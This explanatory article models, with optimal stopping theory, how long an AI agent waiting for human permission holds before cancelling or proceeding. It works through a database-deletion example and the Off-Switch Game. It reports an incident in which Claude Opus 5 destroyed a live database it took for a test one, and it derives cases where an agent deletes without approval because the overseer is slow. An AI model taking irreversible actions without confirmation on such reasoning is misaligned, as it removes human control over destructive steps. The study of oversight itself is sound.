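# Optimal stopping models for an agent awaiting help: when to hold, fall back or proceed

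## What can an agent do while its request for help is unanswered?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or steering a car. Sometimes it needs permission to take the next step, or more information to take it well, so it asks a person. The person may answer in a minute, tomorrow or never. Optimal stopping models give a mathematical way to work out how long the agent should wait and what it should do if it stops waiting.

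A coding agent is cleaning up a company's database and finds a table that no query has used for a year, probably left over from an old version of the product. Removing such tables is part of its job, but the deletion may be impossible to undo, so the agent messages the engineer in charge to ask whether it may go ahead. Asking is standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases among the irreversible actions that need explicit human confirmation. But the engineer may be at lunch, asleep or no longer at the company, and no answer comes.

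### Holding, falling back and proceeding

The agent can *hold*, which means that it takes no irreversible step while the request is pending. Meanwhile, it can still write code that does not touch the table, or search the project's history for the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include both possibilities in a model of several agents that share one busy person, and an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. In their opening example, two coding agents are at a standstill, waiting for the same person to answer. One has asked which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other has asked whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

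Even so, holding has a downside because the task stays unfinished. The *delay cost*, written c, is the loss for each minute the agent remains undecided. It includes the effects of lateness, such as a delayed release, and any danger from standing still. c is much higher for a driverless car that has stopped in a traffic lane to ask a remote operator for advice than for a database clean-up.

A *safe fallback* is a low-risk action that ends the wait at a known loss, B. The coding agent could leave the table alone, cancel the clean-up and write a note explaining why. The car could pull over. Either fallback still carries a loss because somebody has to resume the job later, and whatever depended on it will not happen today.

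Finally, the agent can *proceed* and delete the table without an answer. If the table was unused, there is no further loss. If some monthly billing job still needed it, the loss, L, may be very large. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on a Russian security news site, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

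Asking the question also interrupts the engineer. Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to the notification and to the time the person spends answering. Once the agent is waiting, it can no longer avoid the interruption. The time needed to answer is still avoidable, but for a yes-or-no question it is short enough to ignore.

### The example in numbers

To compare these options, we need to measure their losses in the same unit. Here the unit is one minute of delay, so c = 1 per minute. Suppose cancelling the clean-up is as bad as an hour's delay (B = 60), and deleting a table that was in use is as bad as a delay of nearly 17 hours (L = 1,000). Suppose also that the chance that the deletion is wrong is p = 0.2.

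The *expected cost* of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. For proceeding, it is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200. Each deletion costs either 1,000 or nothing, but a hundred such decisions would cost about 20,000 in total. The fallback, cancelling, always costs 60. An agent that has to stop waiting without an answer should therefore cancel, and its *stopping cost* K, the lower of the two expected costs, is 60.

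Now suppose the engineer replies and is always right. The reply is yes four times in five, and the agent then deletes the table at no further cost. The reply is no one time in five, and the agent then cancels at a cost of 60. The expected *cost after an answer*, A, is therefore 0.2 × 60 = 12. The *value of an answer*, G, is what the answer saves compared with stopping without one, which is 60 − 12 = 48.

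The reply is worth 48 because it prevents an unnecessary cancellation, which costs 60 and would otherwise happen in 80 percent of cases. The 1,000 cost of a mistake does not add to this value, because the agent would not have deleted the table without permission.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | delay cost per minute | 1 |
| B | cost of the safe fallback | 60 |
| L | loss if the agent proceeds and the action is wrong | 1,000 |
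| p | chance that the action is wrong | 0.2 |
| pL | expected cost of proceeding | 200 |
| K | stopping cost, the smaller of pL and B | 60 |
| A | expected cost after an answer, pB | 12 |
| G | value of an answer, K − A | 48 |

These numbers are invented. In a real system, p would probably be the hardest to estimate, because the agent has to judge how likely it is to be wrong. The agent in Antipov's report mistook the live database for a test one, so any estimate of p it made beforehand would presumably have been far too low.

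### How long the answer may take

None of the figures so far depends on the engineer's habits. The *reply time* is the time from the request to the answer. It is random and can be infinite, because some requests never get an answer.

The *hazard rate*, h(t), matters to an agent that is already waiting. It is the chance per minute that the answer comes at time t, given that it has not come before then. Suppose an agent has sent 100 similar requests, 40 of them were still open after an hour, and 2 of those 40 were answered in the next minute. The hazard rate at one hour is then 2/40, or 0.05 per minute. The 60 requests answered within the first hour do not count. In symbols, h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the chance that the answer has come by time t and f(t) is the rate at which F is growing.

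The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Replies are then *memoryless*, meaning that the time already waited doesn't help predict the time remaining. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per minute, the average wait is ten minutes, and after half an hour of silence the average remaining wait is still ten minutes. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, where the person is available with the same probability in each period, whatever happened in earlier periods.

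Real people's reply times are often less regular. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) measured reply times between pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. The most likely reply time was two minutes, and half of the replies came within 47 minutes. The mean was 1,157 minutes, more than 19 hours, because a small share of replies took extremely long. If reply times were memoryless with the same mean, half of the replies would arrive within about 800 minutes.

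The email reply times are *long-tailed*, meaning that their hazard rate eventually falls, so a long silence predicts more silence. The hazard rate averages about 1.5 percent per minute over the first 47 minutes. More than 90 percent of the replies came within a day, which implies an average of only a little over 0.1 percent per minute for the rest of that day. One likely reason for the drop is that the data mix different situations. Someone at a keyboard answers soon, while a message still unanswered hours later has probably reached someone who is asleep, away or not planning to reply. Consistent with this, Kooti and colleagues found slower replies to messages that arrived at night or at the weekend.

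An on-call engineer is not a typical Yahoo Mail user, so their reply times may differ. The email figures also cover only messages that got a reply, so including unanswered messages would make the tail even longer.

### Policies, deadlines and stopping

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. "Hold for 30 minutes, then cancel" is a policy. Under it, a yes after 10 minutes costs 10, all of it for the delay. A no after 10 minutes costs 70, which is 10 for the delay and 60 for the cancellation. If no reply comes within 30 minutes, the total cost is 90, whereas cancelling at the start would have cost 60. Whether the policy is good depends on how often each outcome happens, and therefore on the reply time.

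The 30 minutes in this policy are a *deadline*, the time at which the agent stops holding if no answer has come. With a deadline of zero the agent doesn't hold at all, and with an infinite deadline it holds until an answer comes. If a designer applies the same 30 minutes to every request, whatever the circumstances, the deadline is a *fixed timeout*. A *state-dependent deadline* changes with what the agent observes while it waits. For example, an automatic reply saying that the engineer is on leave until Monday might make the deadline earlier.

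Choosing a deadline is a problem in *optimal stopping*, the branch of probability theory about when to end a process whose future is random. The subject grew out of Abraham Wald's work on sequential statistics in the 1940s, in which a statistician pays for each observation and must decide when to stop. Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives the example of selling a house. One offer comes in each day, and the seller must either take an offer or spend c on living expenses while waiting another day for a better one.

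A stopping rule may use only what has happened so far. The house-seller cannot plan to accept the best offer of the month when it arrives, because nobody will know yet that it is the best. Likewise, the agent cannot plan to hold only for requests that will get a quick answer. The seller sees a new offer every day, but the agent may see nothing until a single reply resolves its request. Silence can still be informative, as the email data suggest, but only if reply times are not memoryless.

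### Where the problem was first posed

Researchers studied when software should ask before they studied what it should do when nobody answers. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz analysed the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to bring up the calendar or draft an appointment.

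Let q be the chance, judged from the text of the message, that the user wants this help. Each combination of what the program does and what the user wants has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the result is. The expected utility of acting is then

q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. On a graph against q each one is a straight line, and the best option is whichever line is highest at the current q. To take some made-up utilities, let acting be worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, doing nothing 0.2 and 1, and asking 0.8 and 0.7. The program should then do nothing when q is below about 0.33, act when q is above about 0.78, and ask in between.

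In this calculation, asking has only two possible values, 0.8 and 0.7, and there is no term for a reply that comes late or not at all. The LookOut program, however, did give up on unanswered questions. It waited for a time that depended on the inferred chance that the user wanted help, and longer if it detected an "hmmm", then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Giving up did little harm, since the user could still open the calendar by hand.

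Research on *adjustable autonomy*, the study of agents that vary how much they decide for themselves by handing decisions to people and taking them back, did not at first treat the missing reply as a problem in its own right. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes assistants that learned from their users which decisions to confirm with them, but it does not cover what an assistant should do if the user ignores the question. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) made that question central. It objects to what it calls one-shot transfers of control, in which an agent chooses once between asking and acting and then sticks to its choice. This had failed in Electric Elves, the researchers' own office-assistant system, where agents waited indefinitely for users who did not respond while colleagues sat in the meeting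 room.

Scerri and colleagues instead planned a sequence of steps in advance. They write H(5)A for a sequence in which the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. A sequence can also include steps that buy time, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes, though the coding agent with its table may not have that option. To compare sequences, they needed the quality of each party's decisions, the probability of a reply at each moment, the harm done by delay, and the benefits and drawbacks of buying time. In Horvitz's case, their model selects the same options as his when waiting does no harm. Once the harm is more than negligible, the choice between asking and acting depends on how fast it builds up. They complain that LookOut does not address late or missing replies, which is a fair criticism of Horvitz's equations but a little unfair to the program itself.

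Some current guidance doesn't account for reply time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent escalate to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. For long tasks, the guide suggests that the agent pause, notify the person and resume when approval comes, but it sets no limit on the wait.

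## How is the wait written as an optimal stopping problem?

If an agent observes nothing except silence while it waits, its whole plan for waiting can be written as one number, the deadline T. Even if it could reconsider every minute, it can work out at the start what it would do after ten minutes without an answer, after eleven minutes and so on. The earliest time at which it would stop is its deadline. Choosing at random among several deadlines doesn't help, because the expected loss is then an average of their expected losses and can't be below the lowest one.

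Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, made a similar point about telephone callers on hold who cannot see the queue. A caller can decide at the start when to hang up, or she can keep reconsidering whether to hang up now. Both lead to the same behaviour if her costs stay as she expected and she updates her forecast of the remaining wait by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. If an agent can observe more than silence, its deadline must depend on the state, so a single number can't describe it.

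### The expected cost of a deadline

Let S(t) be the chance that no answer has come by time t. It starts at 1 and falls as replies become more likely to have arrived. If the agent holds until T and then stops, its expected cost is

J(T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) [c(t) + h(t)A] dt + S(T)K(T)

The integral adds up the costs minute by minute, from the request to the deadline. S(t) multiplies each minute's cost because the agent is still waiting at time t only if no answer has come. Inside the brackets, c(t) is the delay cost for that minute. The other term, h(t)A, is the chance that the answer arrives in that minute multiplied by A, the cost after an answer, which is 12 in the database example.

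The last term of the formula covers the case where no reply arrives by the deadline T. This happens with probability S(T), and the agent then incurs the stopping cost K(T).

Both c and K can change during the wait. For human callers, Mandelbaum and Shimkin separate the value of lost time, which is roughly the same for every minute, from irritation, which builds up faster and faster. Irritation has no obvious counterpart in a database clean-up, but c(t) could still jump at five o'clock if a release is due then. The equation keeps the same form if A also varies during the wait.

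For memoryless replies with an average wait of m minutes, the hazard rate is 1/m and S(t) is e^(−t/m). If the costs are also constant, the integral works out to

J(T) = (cm + A)(1 − e^(−T/m)) + K e^(−T/m)

This is a weighted average of cm + A, the expected cost of waiting for as long as it takes, and K, the cost of stopping at once. A later deadline moves weight from K to cm + A. The table splits J into its parts for an engineer who replies in 30 minutes on average and one who takes 60.

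| Average reply time | Deadline | Delay | After an answer | Stopping | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 18.96 | 7.59 | 22.07 | 48.62 |
| 30 minutes | never | 30 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 23.61 | 4.72 | 36.39 | 64.72 |
| 60 minutes | never | 60 | 12 | 0 | 72 |

With the faster engineer, the agent should wait for the answer however long it takes. A half-hour deadline captures only about 63 percent of the possible saving, because in 37 percent of cases the agent waits 30 minutes and then cancels. With the slower engineer, the agent should cancel immediately. The half-hour deadline is second best in both cases.

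The cost of never stopping is finite here only because memoryless replies always arrive eventually. If one request in a hundred never got an answer, S(t) would never drop below 0.01, and with a delay cost of 1 per minute, the integral would grow without limit.

### When another minute pays

To see how J changes with the deadline, differentiate it with respect to T. S falls at the rate S(T)h(T), so

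J′(T) = S(T) [c(T) + K′(T) − h(T)(K(T) − A)]

K − A is the value of an answer, G. The expected cost is falling, and a further moment of waiting pays, exactly when

h(t)G(t) > c(t) + K′(t)

The left side is the chance per minute of getting an answer multiplied by the answer's value, and the right side is the loss from waiting that minute. S(T) cancels because it multiplies every term.

In the database example, G is 48. Each minute of waiting has an expected gain of 48/30 = 1.6 with the 30-minute engineer and 48/60 = 0.8 with the 60-minute engineer, and a loss of 1 with either. These figures stay constant during the wait, so J either falls throughout or rises throughout as the deadline gets later, which is why a half-hour deadline is never best in the table.

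Mandelbaum and Shimkin derive the same rule for their callers. A caller gains r if she gets through and loses c for each minute on hold, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the hazard rate exceeds c/r, which they call the cost–benefit ratio. If r equals G and K is constant, her expected utility is K − J(T). Their version has no K′ because hanging up is as easy after an hour as after a minute. They also point out that a time when the hazard rate equals the ratio need not be a good time to leave. If the hazard rate is rising as it crosses the ratio, leaving then is worse than leaving slightly earlier or later, because the caller has sat through the unpromising part of the wait and leaves just as her chances improve.

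K′ is the rate at which the cost of stopping rises. Suppose colleagues have begun to plan around the clean-up, so that cancelling costs 60 now and 0.7 more with every minute that passes. Waiting another minute then costs 1.7, which is 1 for the delay plus 0.7 for the rise in the cancellation cost. With the 30-minute engineer, that minute is worth only 1.6, so waiting results in a net loss of 0.1.

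K′ can also be negative. For example, a driverless car creeping towards a lay-by while it waits for its remote operator can pull over more easily in a minute than now. If the loss from stopping falls faster than the loss from delay grows, waiting is better than stopping now, even if nobody will ever answer.

The value of c should include the expected damage from anything that could go wrong while the agent waits. Suppose the agent paused with the clean-up half done, and a server restart in that state would do damage worth 5,000. If the chance of a restart is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the expected damage is 0.5 per minute, and c rises from 1 to 1.5. If the restart also ends the wait, the agent avoids the stopping cost of 60, so the exact increase is 0.0001 × (5,000 − 60), or 0.494. This correction is tiny here, but it would matter if the damage were only slightly greater than the stopping cost.

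### Working backwards from the end

J(T) compares whole plans. *Dynamic programming* reaches the same answer one decision at a time, and it still works when the agent observes more than silence. Let V(t) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards if no answer has come, leaving out the delay the agent has already paid for. At each step, the agent can stop or wait for one more step, so

V(t) = the smaller of K(t) and d + qA + (1 − q)V(next step)

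where d is the expected delay cost during the step and q is the chance that the answer arrives in it. This is a *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. *Optimal Stopping of Markov Chains*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, gives the general form, with costs that depend on the current state. *Optimal stopping*, an online course chapter updated in 2024, lets the costs of stopping and continuing vary with time as well, as K(t) and c(t) do here.

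The equation defines V at each step in terms of V at the next, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backward, a method called *backward induction*. Suppose the agent reconsiders every ten minutes and must cancel by the time the maintenance window closes, after 30 minutes. For the engineer who takes 30 minutes on average to answer, q is about 0.283. The expected delay in a step is about 8.5 minutes, less than ten because the answer may come partway through.

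At 30 minutes the agent has to cancel, so V is 60. At 20 minutes, waiting costs 8.5 + 0.283 × 12 + 0.717 × 60, or about 54.9, which is less than 60, so the agent should hold. Replacing 60 with 54.9 in the same sum gives 51.2 at ten minutes, and replacing it with 51.2 gives 48.6 at the start, which matches J(30) in the table. With the 60-minute engineer, waiting at 20 minutes would cost about 61.8, so the agent should cancel then and V is still 60. The comparison is therefore the same at ten minutes and at the start, and the best plan is to cancel at once.

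Without a closing time, the calculation has no natural starting point. One can invent a closing time, solve the problem, and repeat with later and later closing times. For the 30-minute engineer, V(0) then falls towards 42, the cost of never stopping. The Brown notes prove that this method converges to the right value if the cost of continuing is never negative and the stopping cost is bounded.

Backward induction can be too slow to use when there are many possible histories. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's textbook, gives the example of ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, which produces 10²⁰ histories, too many for a computer. But the waiting agent has only one history without an answer at each step, so a whole day in one-minute steps takes 1,440 short calculations.

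### Looking one step ahead

The *look-ahead rule* avoids the backward calculation. At each step, the agent compares stopping now with waiting one more step and then stopping, ignoring everything later. For a very short step, this is the same as the marginal rule, because waiting for a time δ and then stopping costs about cδ + hδA + (1 − hδ)K(t + δ), which is below K(t) exactly when hG exceeds c + K′.

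The look-ahead rule can only err by stopping too early. When waiting one step beats stopping, holding is right, because the agent already has one plan that is better than stopping now. But waiting ten steps might beat stopping even when waiting one step doesn't. *Optimal stopping* expresses this as an identity in which the full gain from holding equals the gain from one step plus the value of being free to hold for longer afterwards. The look-ahead rule leaves out this second term, which is never negative.

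This matters for the clean-up that gets harder to cancel. Waiting the first minute raises the expected loss by 0.1, so under the look-ahead rule the agent cancels at once and loses 60. As the loss from cancelling grows, an answer that may make cancelling unnecessary becomes more valuable. After about five and a half minutes, waiting another minute lowers the expected loss, and waiting until then adds only about 0.25 in total. An agent that waits for the answer however long it takes loses 30 to the delay on average, and has a one-in-five chance of having to cancel, which by then loses 81 on average. Its expected loss is 46.2, well below the 60 from cancelling at once.

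Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, identified a case in which such a short-sighted rule is good enough. In this *monotone case*, once waiting one more step isn't worthwhile, it won't be worthwhile at any later step, whatever happens in between. Their example resembles the house sale, but the seller can go back to earlier offers. The best offer so far never falls, so the expected improvement from one more offer never grows. If each new offer costs at least as much to obtain as the one before, then once another offer isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. A seller who can't go back to earlier offers is not in the monotone case, because she might turn down a high offer, receive a low one and then have good reason to continue.

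The proof for a problem with a fixed end uses backward induction. Just before the end, only one step remains, so looking one step ahead covers everything that can still happen. One step earlier, if waiting one step is no better than stopping, then in the monotone case the same is true at the next step, so the agent would stop there. The best way to continue is therefore to wait one step and then stop, and the look-ahead rule has already compared that with stopping now. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

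Problems without a fixed end need an extra condition, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a counterexample that shows why. Stopping costs slightly less than 1 at first. At each step there is an even chance that the cost disappears, and otherwise it roughly doubles, so that waiting one step always raises the expected cost by a tiny amount. The look-ahead rule therefore stops immediately, at a cost of almost 1, even though the cost is certain to disappear eventually and waiting until then would cost nothing. The counterexample depends on a stopping cost that can grow without limit, whereas in the database example K, the expected cost of deleting the table without permission, can't exceed 200 as long as L stays at 1,000.

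Ross (1969), in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, extended the result to continuous time, where there is no next step to look at. His rule compares the rate at which the reward for stopping is expected to grow with the rate at which waiting costs money. Apart from some technical conditions, it is optimal if the process is sure to reach a state in which the rule calls for stopping and can never leave the set of such states. The idea of the proof is to move the reward for stopping into the running cost. Doing the same with J gives

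J(T) = K(0) + ∫₀ᵀ S(t) [c(t) + K′(t) − h(t)G(t)] dt

Each moment of waiting now adds its own positive or negative amount to J. In the monotone case, the bracketed term changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, so J falls until the sign changes and rises afterwards. The agent should therefore stop waiting at that point.

With constant G, c and K, the problem is monotone if the hazard rate never rises. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the same condition for a fishing problem from Starr, Wardrop and Woodroofe. An angler pays c per minute to fish a lake that started with n fish, and has caught X. The infinitesimal look-ahead rule is to stop as soon as (n − X)h(t) is no greater than c, and it is optimal if the hazard rate of catching a fish never rises. The agent's problem is the case of a lake with one fish of value G. If the hazard rate can rise, as it might when the engineer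 is in a meeting that is about to end, the rule can make the agent stop too soon.

Information can also arrive too late for a one-step comparison. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a conversation or an AI agent's log as it grows and decide after each turn whether to raise an alarm that the task will fail or wait for more evidence. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Across five datasets, only 5 to 11 percent of turns got a high rating, and the first such turn came, on average, between 59 and 84 percent of the way through. If a monitor looked only one turn ahead, the expected gain from waiting would usually be very small, so it might not wait long enough to reach the informative turns. One existing method in the paper's comparison, FIRMBOUND, uses backward induction to fit alarm thresholds that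 change over time. The paper's own policy, trained by reinforcement learning, achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and earliness.

For an agent that observes only silence, the repair takes little computation. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes Biesterfeld's one-time look-ahead rule, which compares stopping now with waiting until any fixed later time. The rule is exact here because fixed later times are the only alternatives to stopping now. In many other problems it is an approximation, because the best plan may depend on what happens along the way. For the clean-up that gets harder to cancel, the agent would compare 60 with 46.2 and hold.

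### Handing over a decision and taking it back

Scerri and colleagues had already written equations of this kind for their office assistants, though theirs maximise expected utility instead of minimising cost. In the notation used here, their probability density for the person's reply, P(t), is S(t)h(t), and their wait cost, W(t), is the total delay cost up to time t. The expected quality of the person's decision, Q(person), corresponds to −A, and that of the agent's own decision, Q(agent), to −K. "Acting alone" therefore includes cancelling, if that is the best the agent can do without help.

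| Plan | Expected utility | Cost here | With the 30-minute engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Q(agent) − W(0) | J(0) | 60 |
| Hand over for good | ∫₀^∞ P(t)[Q(person) − W(t)] dt | J(∞) | 42 |
| Hand over, take back at T | ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q(person) − W(t)] dt + ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt × [Q(agent) − W(T)] | J(T) | 48.6 at T = 30 |

Scerri and colleagues also include a time after which delay does no further harm, which the table leaves out. They count the harm from the whole wait when it ends, whereas in J it accumulates minute by minute, but the expected totals are the same. A more important difference concerns people who never reply. In the equation for taking control back, the integral of P(t) from T onwards is the chance of a reply after T. It equals S(T) only if a reply always comes eventually. If one request in ten never gets an answer, the equation leaves out those requests, although they are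 the ones for which a deadline matters most. Replacing the integral with S(T) fixes this.

To find the best time to take control back, they suggest setting the derivative of expected utility to zero, which again gives hG = c + K′. When replies are memoryless and costs are constant, there is usually no such time, because J either falls or rises throughout. They therefore use a separate test for whether the agent should ever take control back. It should if, at some point in the wait, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. In the database example, that difference is 48. The expected further delay is always 30 for the 30-minute engineer, which is below 48, so the agent should leave the decision with her. It is always 60 for the 60-minute engineer, so the agent should take the decision back.

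Scerri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if replies are memoryless and delay costs do not accelerate, the agent should leave control with the person indefinitely. They add a condition in brackets, "if the user had originally been given control", which must mean that handing over was worthwhile in the first place. That is true of the 30-minute engineer but not of the 60-minute one. An agent that is already waiting for the slower engineer, perhaps because it misjudged her habits, should cancel now instead of waiting indefinitely.

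A fourth equation adds a step that buys time. In terms of J, the agent accepts a fixed penalty to lower the delay cost that follows. Scerri and colleagues worked this out for memoryless replies and delay costs that grow exponentially, and found that buying time was most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. Extra time probably won't help if the person hardly ever replies, and it isn't needed if they reply quickly. Because the agent can now do more than stop or wait, Scerri and colleagues computed their plans as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the agent picks one of several actions in each state and chance determines the next state. The Bellman equation still applies, but the agent now chooses the best of three options: handing control to someone, buying time or waiting.

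## How risky must an action be before the agent should hold or fall back?

Every example so far has set p, the chance that the action is wrong, to 0.2. The coding agent would waste half an hour by waiting for permission if it were almost sure that nobody used the table, and it could cancel without an answer if it were almost sure that somebody did. Holding makes sense for some values of p in between, which depend on the losses from delay and from a wrong choice.

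### Two cutoffs

When replies are memoryless and costs are constant, a limited wait never beats the better of stopping at once and holding until the answer comes, by the formula for J. So when the agent asks for help, it only needs to compare falling back at once, proceeding at once and holding until the answer comes. Let m be the average reply time in minutes.

- Proceeding costs pL.
- Falling back costs B.
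- Holding until the answer comes costs cm + pB, which is the average delay plus a cancellation whenever the answer is no.

Holding is cheaper than proceeding when cm + pB < pL, or

p > cm/(L − B)

and cheaper than falling back when cm + pB < B, or

p < 1 − cm/B

For the engineer who replies in 30 minutes on average, the first cutoff is 30/940, or about 3.2 percent, and the second is 1 − 30/60, or 50 percent. The agent should delete the table without waiting for an answer if p is below 3.2 percent, cancel if p is above 50 percent, and hold if p is between the two.

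On a graph against p, like the one Horvitz drew for LookOut, each plan is a straight line. Proceeding rises from 0 to 1,000, falling back stays at 60, and holding rises from 30 to 90. If the engineer takes longer to respond, the holding line moves up but keeps the same slope, so the range of p where holding is the lowest of the three shrinks from both ends.

| Average reply time | Proceed below | Fall back above |
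|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.1% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 3.2% | 50% |
| 45 minutes | 4.8% | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 6% |

The range vanishes when the two cutoffs meet. Setting cm/(L − B) equal to 1 − cm/B gives cm = B(1 − B/L), which is 56.4 in the example. When cm is larger than this, holding never has the lowest cost. The only cutoff left is p = B/L = 6 percent, where proceeding and falling back cost the same. The 60-minute engineer is just past the point where the cutoffs meet, so she is too slow to be worth waiting for at any level of risk, not only at p = 0.2.

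### Why near-certainty makes an answer worth little

As deleting the table becomes more dangerous, the agent should stop waiting for the engineer and cancel, because cancelling already avoids the danger. If p is 0.95, the engineer would say no 95 times in 100, and the agent would cancel just as it would have without an answer. The answer changes the outcome only in the other five cases, where it prevents a cancellation that loses 60. It is therefore worth 3 on average, so the agent should accept an average wait of no more than three minutes.

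More generally, the value of an answer is

G = the smaller of p(L − B) and (1 − p)B

The first expression applies when p is below 6 percent, where an agent without an answer would proceed, and the second applies when p is above it. G peaks at 56.4 when p is 6 percent and falls to zero at both ends.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) derived the same expression in *The Off-Switch Game*, which studies when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. In their game, the robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has an uncertain utility U for the person, and switching off has a utility of zero. If the person always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where U is positive and the expected harm avoided in cases where U is negative. In the database example,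 U is 60 for a correct deletion, which saves a cancellation, and −940 for a wrong one, which is 940 worse than cancelling. These values give G.

In their game the person's decision takes no time, so waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. When delay has a cost, waiting is worthwhile only if G also exceeds cm. If the agent thinks p is 2 percent, G is 18.8, so it would wait for an engineer who replies in ten minutes on average but go ahead without one who takes 30. An agent may therefore defer to a fast overseer but not to a slow one, even if both give perfect answers.

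### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the engineer approves 5 percent of the wrong deletions, perhaps because she doesn't know about the monthly billing job. The cost after an answer becomes

A = 0.2 × (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 21.4

instead of 12, and the break-even wait falls from 48 minutes to 38.6. The 30-minute engineer is still worth waiting for. If she missed more than about 9.6 percent of wrong deletions, she would not be.

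The opposite mistake matters much less here. If she refused 5 percent of the correct deletions, A would rise by only 0.8 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.4.

Missed errors raise the lower cutoff only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 percent, but reduce the upper cutoff from 50 to 28 percent. Near the upper cutoff, the agent's alternative is to cancel, which carries no risk of a wrong deletion, whereas a mistaken yes results in a loss of 1,000. A mistaken yes also becomes more likely as the deletion becomes more likely to be wrong.

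Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error. Their extreme example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. Giving him an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and his judgement is poor. Their calculations assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. That is a reasonable model of someone who thinks about each request, but it fits the database example badly. Under their formula, a person who approves 5 percent of deletions that are 940 worse than cancelling would also refuse about 45 percent of the correct ones, because those are worth only 60. An engineer who approves requests without reading them would instead approve every bad deletion and refuse no correct ones. It seems safer to estimate the rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

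*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of *bounded rationality*, in which people choose imperfectly. It proves that a robot will defer to such a person only if it is uncertain about what they want. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, and the cutoffs give the amount needed. For example, with the engineer who misses 5 percent, an agent at p = 0.4 is very uncertain but should still cancel.

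### The same thresholds in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, order a test first or withhold treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. In between, she should test and base the decision on the result. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

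Treating corresponds to deleting the table, withholding to cancelling, and testing to holding for the engineer's answer. A high probability of disease favours treatment, but a high p counts against deletion, so the thresholds here are stated as the chance that the deletion is right. For the 30-minute engineer with perfect answers, the agent should cancel if that chance is below 50 percent (the testing threshold), delete if it is above 96.8 percent (the test-treatment threshold), and hold if it is in between.

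If no test is available, there is a single threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit of a correct deletion is 60 and the net harm of a wrong one is 940, so the agent needs to be at least 94 percent sure that the deletion is right, which is equivalent to the earlier 6 percent cutoff.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain how an unreliable test fits in. A result is only useful if it can carry the probability across the single threshold. Take the engineer who misses 5 percent of wrong deletions. If p starts at 20 percent, her yes lowers it to 1.2 percent, which is below 6 percent, so the agent should go ahead. If p starts at 60 percent, her yes lowers it only to 7 percent, and the agent should cancel whatever she says. The dividing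 line is at 56 percent, above which even an instant answer has no value.

The delay then lowers the upper cutoff from 56 to 28 percent. De Rooij and colleagues make the same kind of correction for expensive or invasive tests, which may not be worth doing even when the result could change the decision. The arrival time of a lab result is usually easier to predict than that of an engineer's reply. This difference doesn't affect the cutoffs as long as each unit of delay causes the same loss and the agent intends to wait for the answer, because only the average wait enters the calculation.

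### Learning while the question is open

So far, p has stayed the same until the engineer replies, but it can change sooner if the agent looks for evidence while it holds. Suppose the agent checks old query logs. If the table is in use, each log has a 50 percent chance of showing a query. If it isn't, no log will show one. Each clean log then halves the odds that the deletion is wrong. Starting from 20 percent, p falls to 11.1 percent after one clean log, 5.9 percent after two and 3.0 percent after three. That is below 3.2 percent, so if there are no more logs to check, the agent should delete the table without waiting longer. If a log does show a query, p rises to 1 and the agent should cancel.

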